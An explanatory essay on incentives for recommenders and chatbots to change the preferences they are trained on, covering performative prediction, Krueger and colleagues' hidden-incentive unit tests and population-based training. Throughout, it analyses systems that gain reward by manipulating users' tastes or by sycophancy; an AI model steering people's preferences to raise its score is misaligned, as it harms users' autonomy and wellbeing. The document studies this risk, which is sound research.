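# Incentives for learning systems to influence the human preferences they optimize

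## How a system trained on human responses can gain by changing them

Recommender systems and chatbots learn from the people who use them. A video app records what its users watch, and a chatbot's developer collects thumbs-up ratings and asks people which of two answers they prefer. Training then adjusts the system so that its later outputs score better on the same measure. Developers hope a better score means the system is better at giving people what they want, but the score depends on the person as well as the output, and the output can change the person. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict.

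A system has an influence incentive when changing a person's preferences would raise the system's measured performance. Whether it acts on that incentive depends on how its developers train it.

### Policies, rewards and losses

A learning system contains many adjustable numbers, called its model parameters (φ). Training adjusts these numbers and takes two main forms.

In supervised learning, the system makes predictions, and training compares them with what happened. A loss measures the error. If a model gives probability p that a user will click on a video, a standard loss is −log p when the user clicks and −log(1 − p) when the user doesn't. For a prediction of 80%, the loss is 0.22 if the user clicks and 1.61 if the user doesn't. Training changes the model's parameters φ to reduce the average loss over many examples. The usual theory assumes that these examples come from a fixed source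 that the predictions don't affect.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts and then receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Training changes φ so that the policy yields more total reward.

The optimization horizon (H) is the number of future steps of reward that count when training evaluates an action. A discount factor (γ) between 0 and 1 can also shrink later rewards, so that training maximizes the expected value of the first H terms of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. A system is myopic if its horizon is one step or γ is zero, because rewards after the first do not count.

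The last term, preference state (θ), means everything in a person that determines how they respond to or rate the system at a given time. This is broader than "preferences" in the everyday sense. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, include beliefs and emotions. A person might click on a video in one state and ignore it in another. So the reward for an action depends on θ, and θ may depend on what the system did earlier.

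### Training on clicks, ratings and comparisons

Most social media platforms, according to *Bonsai* (2025), train supervised models to predict whether a user will click, watch or comment, and rank posts mainly by those predictions. The social network X, for example, ranks its For You feed by a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. Other recommenders use reinforcement learning, with very different horizons. One YouTube system counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *RecoMind* (2025) describes how to move from a "one-step greedy" model, which picks what looks best now, to a policy optimized over a whole session. The system in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) learns from real viewing on the Kuaishou video apps, which have 400 million daily users. Reinforcement learning does not by itself imply a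 long horizon. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a recommender one item at a time, with a fixed ranking model supplying the reward.

Chatbots usually go through both forms of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised training on examples of good responses, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. In an April 2025 update, one of those signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People cannot rate every response during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements.

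In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta combined two kinds of human feedback. They trained one reward model on a million chatbot responses to predict whether a user would react with a heart, using the click loss above with hearts in place of clicks. They trained another, for helpfulness, on annotators' comparisons between answers. This second model gives each answer a score, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. The team then optimized the chatbot against both reward models and a third for safety. In a live test, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version that put no weight on hearts.

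### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A user clicks on 50% of varied items and on 30% of sensational ones. After ten sensational items the user's taste changes, and from then on they click on 80% of sensational items. A recommender earns one point per click and has 100 items to show. Compare two policies, one that serves the existing taste with varied items throughout and one that shows only sensational items:

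| Policy | Clicks from first 10 items | Clicks from next 90 items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the existing taste | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Change the taste | 3 | 72 | 75 |

Over 100 items, changing the user's taste gets one and a half times as many clicks as serving it. Over ten items it gets only 3 clicks, against 5, because the lost clicks come first and the gains come later. Changing the taste comes out ahead from 17 items on. A myopic recommender compares only the immediate click rates, 50% for varied items and 30% for items that would change the taste, so it shows varied items and the taste stays the same. Discounting future clicks also favors leaving the taste alone. With 100 items to show, changing it gives the higher discounted total only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.91.

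Each click adds one point to the total, whether it comes from the old taste or the new one.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The worry that recommenders manipulate their users may involve up to three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that the system's outputs affect preferences. Books, teachers and friends do this too, and so would a feed that nobody had optimized. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that anyone who chooses a recommender is implicitly choosing which internal states to induce in its users. That seems right, but it doesn't establish in which direction users change or whether the system gains from the change.

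The next claim is that the changed preferences raise the reward. This does not follow from the first claim, and unless it holds, the system has no incentive to influence preferences. Suppose the ten sensational items had raised the user's click rate on such items only to 40%. The user's taste would still have changed, but the total would be 3 + 36 = 39 clicks, compared with 50 if the system had left the taste alone. Or suppose the click rate does reach 80%, but the user gets sick of the app and quits after 30 items. The total would then be 19 clicks.

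The strongest claim, that training selects the policy *because* the changed preferences raise the reward, is also the hardest to establish. A different user might click on 60% of sensational items at first and on 80% after the first ten. Even a myopic recommender will show this user sensational items, since 60% beats 50%. The user's taste shifts and the total rises to 78, so both of the milder claims are true. But the shift played no part in the choice, because the recommender would have shown the same items to someone whose click rate stayed at 60%.

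This suggests testing whether training again with θ held fixed produces the same policy. It does for the second user but not for the first. If the first user's taste stays at 30%, a hundred sensational items earn only 30 clicks, so only the later rise to 80% can explain why a policy would show them. The test is easy to run in a simulation, but nobody can hold θ fixed in real people, which is a large part of why the third claim is so difficult to check on deployed systems. The 28% rise in hearts at Meta, for instance, shows that training found responses that attract more hearts, but not that any user's preference state changed, let alone that training exploited the change.

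A user's preferences can change in the same way whether the system gains from changing them or changes them only as a side effect, and the change can be harmful in both cases. The remedies differ, because cutting the system's planning horizon to one step fully protects the user in the first case but does nothing in the second.

### An incentive without an intention

In this literature, a system can have an incentive without wanting anything. Krueger and colleagues say a learner has an incentive for any behaviour that can improve its performance. In the worked example, the recommender has an incentive to change the user's taste because doing so earns a total of 75 rather than 50, whatever goes on inside the recommender. Training by simple trial and error could run many variants of a policy on similar users and keep those with the highest totals. A variant that happens to open with ten sensational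 items would do well and be kept, though no part of it needs to represent the user's taste or contain anything like a plan to change it.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish incentive from intent. They use "intent" only for systems that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how their behaviour affects an objective. The designers need not intend the influence either. Someone who tells a recommender to maximize clicks over a session may never have considered that the session could change the user.

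Carroll and colleagues argue that the incentive to influence people depends on the entire training setup, not just the objective. For example, maximizing clicks rewards changing the first user over 100 items but penalizes it over ten. The incentive is also weak if the system's outputs hardly move θ, or can move it only by giving up a lot of reward.

A system with an incentive to change human responses will not necessarily do so. A recommender that learns from too little data may never discover that ten poor results are followed by ninety good ones. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish between incentives that are merely present, incentives that a training method would reveal, and incentives that a trained system pursues.

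### Russell's argument

The best-known statement of the worry is in *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argued that social media algorithms designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what they see, change people's preferences to make them more predictable, rather than simply showing them things they already like. A predictable user is easier to supply with items that they will click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he linked the process to the resurgence of fascism. *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*, an August 2019 opinion piece in Wired by Russell, Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, traced the problem to a simple mistake by the designers, who "assumed that human tastes are fixed."

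The idea appeared earlier in *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017), which described the curation of a social network feed as a reinforcement learning problem and argued that the algorithm could learn to manipulate users without the operator intending it. In one example, a network earns money from advertisements for energy drinks. A simple algorithm shows the advertisements to a student who is up late before an exam. An algorithm with a longer horizon might learn to sell more drinks by showing content that disrupts the student's sleep.

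A system rewarded for accurate predictions and one rewarded for clicks can have reasons to push people in different directions. A user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable but never clicks. In the worked example, predictability and clicks happen to rise together. Someone who knows only the click rate can guess the next response correctly 50% of the time when the rate is 50%, and 80% of the time when it is 80%.

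Russell's argument also makes all three claims at once, about systems that were already running. The third claim is the most open to challenge. Carroll and colleagues (2022) connect the incentive to change preferences with training over long horizons, while recommenders have traditionally been myopic. A recommender with a long horizon might also gain so much from matching items to existing tastes that any gain from changing those tastes can't be distinguished from noise. Russell's conclusion could still be right, but it depends on details of training that his argument leaves out.

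The formal models supply those details, and each addresses a different question. The first is where repeated retraining ends up when a model's predictions change the outcomes it predicts, and whether that is the best achievable result. The second is which training methods would find that influence raises the system's score. The third is whether a designer can tell, before building the system, if the incentive is there from a diagram of what affects what. The fourth is which θ to use for scoring if a system's actions change θ. In the example, 72 of the 75 clicks come from a taste that the user did not have at the start, and someone has to decide whether those clicks should count.

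## Predictions that change what they predict

When a video app's model predicts that a user will like a video, the app shows it prominently, and the user becomes more likely to click on it. The prediction helps bring about its own outcome. Traffic predictions can do the opposite, because drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call any such effect of a prediction on its target "performativity".

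In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could never produce a reliable forecast, since any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a partial answer. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and that the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast. Then at least one forecast comes true after publication, because the graph of outcome against forecast is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side, and it has to meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

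That answer concerns a single public number, but a recommender makes a separate prediction for each user. Its developer also keeps retraining it on what users did next. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked what model this retraining eventually produces and whether a different one would have done better.

### From a model to the data it causes

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data distribution of ordinary supervised learning with a map, D, from the model's parameters φ to D(φ), the distribution of data that the developer would see after deploying the model with those parameters. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the data caused by the system's own outputs. D specifies only the resulting distribution, not why people respond as they do.

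The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it causes:

PR(φ) = average of loss(z; φ), for data points z drawn from D(φ)

The parameters appear twice in this formula. They determine the predictions, as in ordinary training, and also the data used to score those predictions.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A developer who deploys a stable model, collects new data and retrains will get the same model. Checking for stability therefore takes only the current data, but checking for optimality is much harder because it requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. If predictions have no effect on the data, D(φ) is the same for every φ, and the stable and optimal models are both the ordinary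 best fit.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model gives heads a probability of 1/2 + φX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εφX, where μ is the real connection between the feature and the outcome, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect on the outcome.

In this example, heads stands for a click, X is +1 for videos on familiar topics and −1 for videos on unfamiliar ones, μ = 0.2, and ε = 0.25. A model with φ = 0 predicts 50% for everything, and users then click on 70% of familiar videos and 30% of unfamiliar ones. The developer retrains using squared loss, the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none). The best fit matches the click rates in the latest data, so each round's φ is 0.2 plus a quarter of the previous round's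 φ.

| Model | φ | Predicted clicks, familiar topics | Actual clicks after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| First retraining | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Second retraining | 0.25 | 75% | 76.3% | 0.181 |
| Third retraining | 0.2625 | 76.3% | 76.6% | 0.179 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Retraining converges to μ/(1 − ε), or 0.267, where the predictions are exactly right. The loss is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4, where the model predicts 90% but the true rate is 80%.

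The two parts of the expected squared loss explain why. If the true probability is q and the prediction is p, the loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first part is how unpredictable the outcome is, even for someone who knows q, and the second is the model's error. At the stable point, the error is zero and the first part is 0.179. At the optimum, the error adds 0.01, but the outcome is more lopsided, so the first part falls to 0.16. By exaggerating, the model makes users easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the added error raises it. This is a simple example of Russell's worry about predictable users.

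The gap can be much wider than in this example. With a weak taste (μ = 0.05) and a strong effect of predictions (ε = 0.44), the starting model gets clicks on 55% of familiar videos. Retraining raises this to 59%. The optimal model raises it to 73% but predicts 92%.

### When retraining settles down

In the coin example, each round of retraining closes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss and the data meet certain conditions.

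The loss must be strongly convex. Plotted against φ it forms a bowl, with curvature of at least some number α everywhere, so it has one lowest point and a small tilt moves that point only a little. The loss must also be smooth, which means that a small change in the data or in φ can change its slope by at most β times as much. And the data must not be too sensitive to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they cause may differ by at most εd. (The measure here is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.)

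Suppose two successive models differ by d. Their data then differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Since the average loss has curvature of at least α, its lowest point moves by at most (εβ/α)d. If ε is smaller than α/β, that factor is below 1, so each retraining changes the model by less than the one before, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

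Retraining can fail if any of these conditions does:

- If the loss is a straight line in φ instead of a bowl, the best model always sits at one end of the allowed range. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the data then reverse the slope, so that retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond.
- A kink in the loss, which breaks smoothness, can produce a similar endless swing.
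- If the data are too sensitive, the models can run away. Suppose the outcome is always 1 + εφ and the model predicts φ. With ε = 2, retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and 15. A stable model exists at −1, but retraining moves away from it.
- If the data jump, there may be no stable model at all. Let the outcome be 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every time. Predicting 1/2 would cut the loss from 1 to 0.25.

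Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with 18,357 records from a credit-scoring dataset. Simulated loan applicants could adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look like safer borrowers. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants adjusted slightly, but did not settle when they adjusted a lot.

Real recommenders do not fit the theorem well. Farina and Perdomo (2026) write in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that the standard loss for click prediction is not strongly convex unless the developer adds a penalty on large parameters, and that data often change abruptly when predictions change slightly. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can decide whether a student gets help. Similarly,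 a tiny difference in scores can decide which video takes the top slot in a ranking.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model into two parts:

PR(new model) = its loss on the current data + the change in its loss once it has changed the data

A developer can reduce the first part through "learning", which means finding patterns in the current data. The developer can reduce the second part through "steering", which means moving people toward behaviour on which the model scores better.

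In the coin example, suppose the stable model is running and the developer considers switching to φ = 0.4. The new model looks worse on the current data, with a loss of 0.197 against 0.179 for the old one. But deploying it would change the data and lower its loss by 0.027, to 0.170. Retraining would not lead to this switch, because it compares models only on existing data. A developer who started at the optimum and retrained repeatedly would move from 0.4 to 0.3, then to 0.275, and eventually back to the stable point.

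Plain retraining therefore adapts to the data it causes without aiming for any particular data, whereas minimizing performative risk rewards a model for steering that data. In the coin example, the incentive to influence exists under both methods, but exact retraining does not reveal it.

A company's loss function may not make clear which of the two the company is doing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that deploy slightly different models, measure each one's loss afterwards, and move toward the better ones. Other methods search more widely, or estimate D and optimize against the estimate. A company makes the same kind of comparison if it tries several models on live users and keeps whichever predicts best at the end of the trial, even if it trained each model by ordinary supervised learning. Any steering during the trial then counts in a model's favor.

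Users can still change when there is no steering. In the coin example, retraining alone moves clicks on familiar topics from 70% to 76.7%, two thirds of the way to the 80% that the optimal model produces. The effect can be much larger. If an app pushes more videos to users whom it expects to watch more, a user might watch for one hour a day plus 0.9 hours for every hour predicted. Starting from a prediction of zero, retraining gives predictions of 1 hour, then 1.9, then 2.71, and eventually settles at 10. The user then watches for ten hours a day, even though no step of the training favored a model for its effect on the user. This example meets every condition of the theorem, and the final prediction is perfectly accurate, optimal and stable.

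A stable model can also predict badly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can have very high performative risk, and compare them to people in an echo chamber, who hear nothing that challenges their views. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is steep enough, but this guarantee is weak when the data respond strongly.

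In a variant of the coin example, retraining leads to the model with the highest loss of any allowed. Let μ = 0, so that the two kinds of video start out equally popular, let ε = 0.9, and restrict φ to between −1/2 and 1/2. At φ = 1/2, the model predicts that users will click on every video of one kind and none of the other. They click on 95% and 5%, and the loss is 0.05. Retraining then lowers φ to 0.45, then 0.405, and so on toward 0, where users click on half the videos of each kind and the loss is 0.25. Yet users might well prefer this model, since the one with the lowest loss is accurate because its own predictions made one kind of video much more popular than the other.

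### How far a firm can move people

How much a firm can gain from steering people depends on how far it can move them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) propose a measure of this in *Performative Power*. For each action the firm could take, such as changing its ranking algorithm, they consider how much each user's data would differ from what they would have been without that action, and average this difference over all users. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages.

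Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect performative power to performative risk. Under some regularity conditions, the performative risk of a model that best fits the current data exceeds that of the optimal model by at most a constant times the firm's performative power. So a firm with no power can do no better than learn from current data. If it has a lot of power, it may gain by steering, though the bound doesn't guarantee this.

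In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most performative power, and that personalization increases this power while outside options reduce it. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. This last result probably has little bearing on social media, where an app that holds years of a user's history and contacts is hard to replace.

Search engines provide a measured case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a 2024 experiment in which a browser extension rearranged people's search results. Consistently ranking the top result lower distorted its traffic by as much as 66%. They then apply this to a hypothetical shopping site. Suppose that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and that the effect is a fifth smaller than 66%, to allow for time spent in second place. Google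 could then influence about 30% of the traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). All of these inputs except the 66% are assumptions.

This kind of power is power over behaviour, which can change while a person's preference state θ stays the same. For example, people click less on a demoted search result partly because fewer of them notice it.

### The theory in 2026

Most research since 2020 has studied stability. Optimality needs much stricter conditions, as *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes, and only a few papers attempt it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, explains that finding an optimal model usually means exploring the whole map D. The developer must either try many models on real people or have a good mathematical description of how people respond.

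Such descriptions are scarce, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records D by deploying a series of models and observing the results. Collecting one would be slow, expensive and possibly unethical. Drivers may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, but loan applicants could take years to respond to a new lending model. Most experiments instead take a real dataset and add an invented response, as the credit simulation did. Although the theorems are proved, hardly anyone has measured how sensitive real people's data are to a model.

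Even stability is hard to reach once the data respond strongly to the model. The retraining theorem stops applying at εβ/α = 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just beyond this threshold, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which probably has no efficient algorithm.

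Farina and Perdomo get around this by letting the developer use a mixture of models. In their smoothed version of retraining, the developer fits each new model to all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch. At the end, the developer keeps the models from all rounds and picks one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture causes. They prove that smoothed retraining approaches stability without any assumption about D, so the result holds however strongly or abruptly people respond.

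The proof relies on a property of many online learning algorithms called "no regret". Over many rounds, the average loss of such an algorithm is almost as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. This holds for any sequence of data, even if someone chooses each data point after seeing the latest model, so it also holds when the data come from people reacting to that model. If no single model would have done better on the data that arose, the mixture of all the models used is stable by definition, apart from sampling noise that averages out.

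In the example with no stable model, ordinary retraining that starts from a prediction of 1 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. From the same start, smoothed retraining predicts the average of all past outcomes, which gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. In this case 1/2 is also the optimal prediction.

Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for smoothed retraining requires the loss to be strongly convex, and their guarantee for gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each data point, requires it to be convex. For large neural networks, the loss is generally neither. The result is still a big advance on the 2020 theorem, whose limit on sensitivity was its least realistic condition for systems that people use every day.

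Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result helps explain why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true of loops in which the model keeps adjusting to its own effects, but the result gives less assurance about the effects on people. The app that settled at ten hours of viewing a day was stable. Farina and Perdomo also extend their result to data that depend on every model deployed so far, as when a long series of playlists shapes a listener's taste. In that setting, they guarantee that no fixed model would have predicted better on the data that arose. But the data may never settle, and a different model might have led to listeners with quite different tastes.

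They leave open which conditions on D would make stable models optimal too. Such conditions would be good for a developer who wants accurate predictions but more ambiguous for anyone worried about influence, because an optimal model has already made whatever gains steering offers.

### What performative risk does not measure

Performative risk measures how good predictions are and has no term for what people want. The ten-hour viewer counts as a complete success because the model predicts the viewing exactly. A developer could replace prediction error with another loss, such as lost revenue, but the optimum would then favor profitable users over predictable ones and still leave out users' own interests.

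Some researchers have looked at those interests separately. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss a 2018 study of lending, where a default costs the lender money and also leaves the borrower poorer, but the training objective normally includes only the lender's loss. The study found that adding common fairness rules as constraints on that objective may not help a disadvantaged group in the long run. They also describe a 2021 result about people who change their features to get a favorable decision. Under the standard assumption that everyone responds with perfect rationality, the optimal decision rule places a greater burden on the people it judges than it does under a broad range of other assumptions about their behavior. Lowering performative risk can therefore lead to worse outcomes for people.

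The map D also leaves out how a change came about. Clicks on familiar topics might rise from 70% to 77% because the app now shows those videos more prominently, or because users have come to like them more. Both produce the same data and the same risk. In its basic form, D also has no memory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues emphasize, so a given model always leads to the same data, whatever came before it. D therefore cannot represent a taste that forms over ten sensational videos and then persists. Extensions with memory let the next distribution of data depend on the last one, but they still carry forward only a distribution of data. Asking whether a user's preferences changed, and by whose standards the change was good, requires a model that represents θ itself.

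## Hidden incentives and the training methods that reveal them

In the coin example, comparing models after deployment favors steering, while ordinary retraining with the same loss does not. To look for this kind of difference, Krueger and colleagues built small environments in which a learner could do better by changing its own future data, then checked which training methods led it to do so. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented an early version of this work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a workshop in 2019, the year before *Performative Prediction* appeared.

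### Changing who uses the system, or what they want

Auto-induced distributional shift takes two forms in a recommender. The system can change who uses it, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a media outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. If the readers who stay are easier to predict, predictions become more accurate even though nobody's taste has changed. The system can also change what a given user wants, which is called concept shift. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which seeing a fake news story even once made people more likely to believe it, and presumably more interested in similar stories.

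Only concept shift requires a change in someone's preference state θ. Covariate shift can improve a metric just by removing people, if the metric is an average. Suppose an app has 100 users, half of whom click on 80% of items and half on 40%. The average click rate is 60%. If everyone in the second half quits, the average rises to 80%, but the total number of clicks when each user is shown one item falls from 60 to 40. A developer therefore has an incentive to drive these users away when optimizing the average, but not when optimizing the total.

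Neither form is always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts, which is what its designers want.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the trained system shows the behaviour.

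In the worked example, there is an incentive to change the user's taste when clicks are totaled over 100 items. Training a myopic recommender does not reveal this incentive, however much data it gets, but training on total clicks would.

Hidden incentives are common in machine learning. A model would score better on a test if it memorized the answers, so developers keep the test data out of training. This hides the incentive without removing it, and only as long as the data stay separate. Training methods can also hide an incentive to influence users. A developer who doesn't realize this may reveal the incentive through a change that looks harmless, without changing the loss or the reward.

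Hiding a system's incentive to influence users' preferences does not prevent the influence, since preferences can still change as a side effect of what the system does. Krueger and colleagues think hiding the incentive is often better than rewarding a system for keeping preferences as they are. People also change their minds because of good arguments and new evidence, and a system rewarded for preserving preferences would have a reason to interfere with that.

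Experiments can't easily show whether an incentive is hidden, because a learner may ignore an incentive due to the training method, too little data, or chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests", named after the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of software. The tests are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals. In both, a learner can improve its later results by doing worse now, and it passes if it does not do this.

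### A worse prediction that makes the next one easier

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, a steady number and a switchable number. The steady number always has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The switchable number is exactly 0 if the learner's previous prediction for the steady number was above 0.5. Otherwise, it has a mean of 0 and a variance of σ². The loss is the squared error.

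At any single step, the best prediction is 0 for both numbers. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the steady number adds about 0.25 to the expected loss at that step but reduces the loss at the next step by σ². If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 has a total loss of 2 per step, while one that keeps predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the steady number has a loss of about 1.25. As with the optimal model in the coin example, a deliberately inaccurate prediction lowers the overall loss by making outcomes more predictable.

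Ordinary gradient descent passes the test. It moves each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error on the current data, which for the steady number is toward 0 on average. The reduction in the other number's error comes one step later, so it does not affect this adjustment.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement learning test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other one does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the agent's opponent is its own previous action:

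| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating adds 1 to the next reward, whatever the agent does then. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and an agent that always cooperates earns 0. With a discount factor γ above 1/2, cooperating is better, because the later gain of 1, worth γ after discounting, exceeds the immediate loss of 1/2.

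The names are a little misleading, because an agent that cooperates fails the test. Cooperating means giving up reward now to reach a state that yields more reward later, as a recommender does when it shows ten unpopular items to change a user's taste. A developer who sets γ to zero wants a myopic agent, which should defect.

The agent cannot observe its previous action. Its policy is a single number, the probability p of defecting, and its long-run average reward is −p/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 and trained it with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely when more reward follows them. The agent chooses each action independently of the last, so its previous action is equally likely to have been cooperative whether it now defects or cooperates. Defecting therefore earns 1/2 more on average, and training raises p until the agent nearly always defects. It passes,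 even though every increase in p lowers its long-run reward.

### How an outer loop brings the incentive back

Population-based training, a method from 2017, trains many learners side by side. After every interval of T steps, it does three things:

1. It measures how well each learner performs.
2. It replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%. The copies include the model parameters φ and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training adjustment.
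3. It makes small random changes to the hyperparameters.

The ordinary training of each learner is the inner loop, and the repeated selection among learners is the outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to both unit tests without changing the loss or the rewards. Learners that had passed now often failed. Failures became more common with larger populations (they tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the prisoner's dilemma) and with shorter intervals between selections. A large population is more likely to include a learner that cooperates a lot by chance, and frequent selection gives the outer loop more opportunities to copy it. Chance can also lead to failure in the supervised test, where noise in the data can push a learner's prediction for the steady number above 0.5. Its losses then fall, and selection favors it.

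One explanation is that the outer loop works over a longer time span than the inner loop. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the total reward over the last T steps. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of a single step, probably because an agent's current action correlates with its previous one. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous step, so it earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −1/2. Selecting on a single step's reward therefore favors cooperators, even though cooperating lowers the reward for that step.

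In an example adapted from Krueger and colleagues, there is no inner loop, and five agents all cooperate and earn 0 each. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection copies it over another agent. The copy also earns 1/2 at first, because it replaces an agent that had just cooperated. After that, both defectors earn −1/2 while the other three agents earn 0, and selection replaces both defectors with cooperators within a few steps.

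### A myopic method that fails without an outer loop

The correlation can cause problems even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment, it chose at random 10% of the time. With γ = 0, each estimate is the average reward the agent received immediately after taking that action.

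If each action came equally often after cooperation and after defection, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. But a Q-learning agent mostly repeats its previous action, so most of its defections follow defections and earn −1/2, while most of its cooperations follow cooperations and earn 0. The averages then mix the effect of an action with the effect of the state in which the agent usually takes it.

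In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Ten runs failed in a larger set of 30 that included these five. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed close to −0.07. A random defection during a cooperative stretch earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is the higher of the two, the agent defects repeatedly and earns −1/2 each time, which lowers the estimate again. In runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, the agents still hadn't settled on defecting.

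To produce the failures, Krueger and colleagues started the agent just after a cooperative step and gave it one artificial memory of defecting and earning −1/2. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that Q-learning usually fails.

A recommender could make the same mistake. In the worked example, a user who sees 100 sensational items clicks on 75 of them. Suppose a developer's records come from users like this one and from users who saw only varied items. A model trained without data on what each user saw before would learn click rates of 75% for sensational items and 50% for varied ones. It would then show sensational items to new users, who at first click on only 30% of them. Although the model optimizes only for the next click, it ends up with the policy that changes people's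 taste. A model that uses each user's history would avoid the mistake.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. The developer runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If N is larger than T, the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round.

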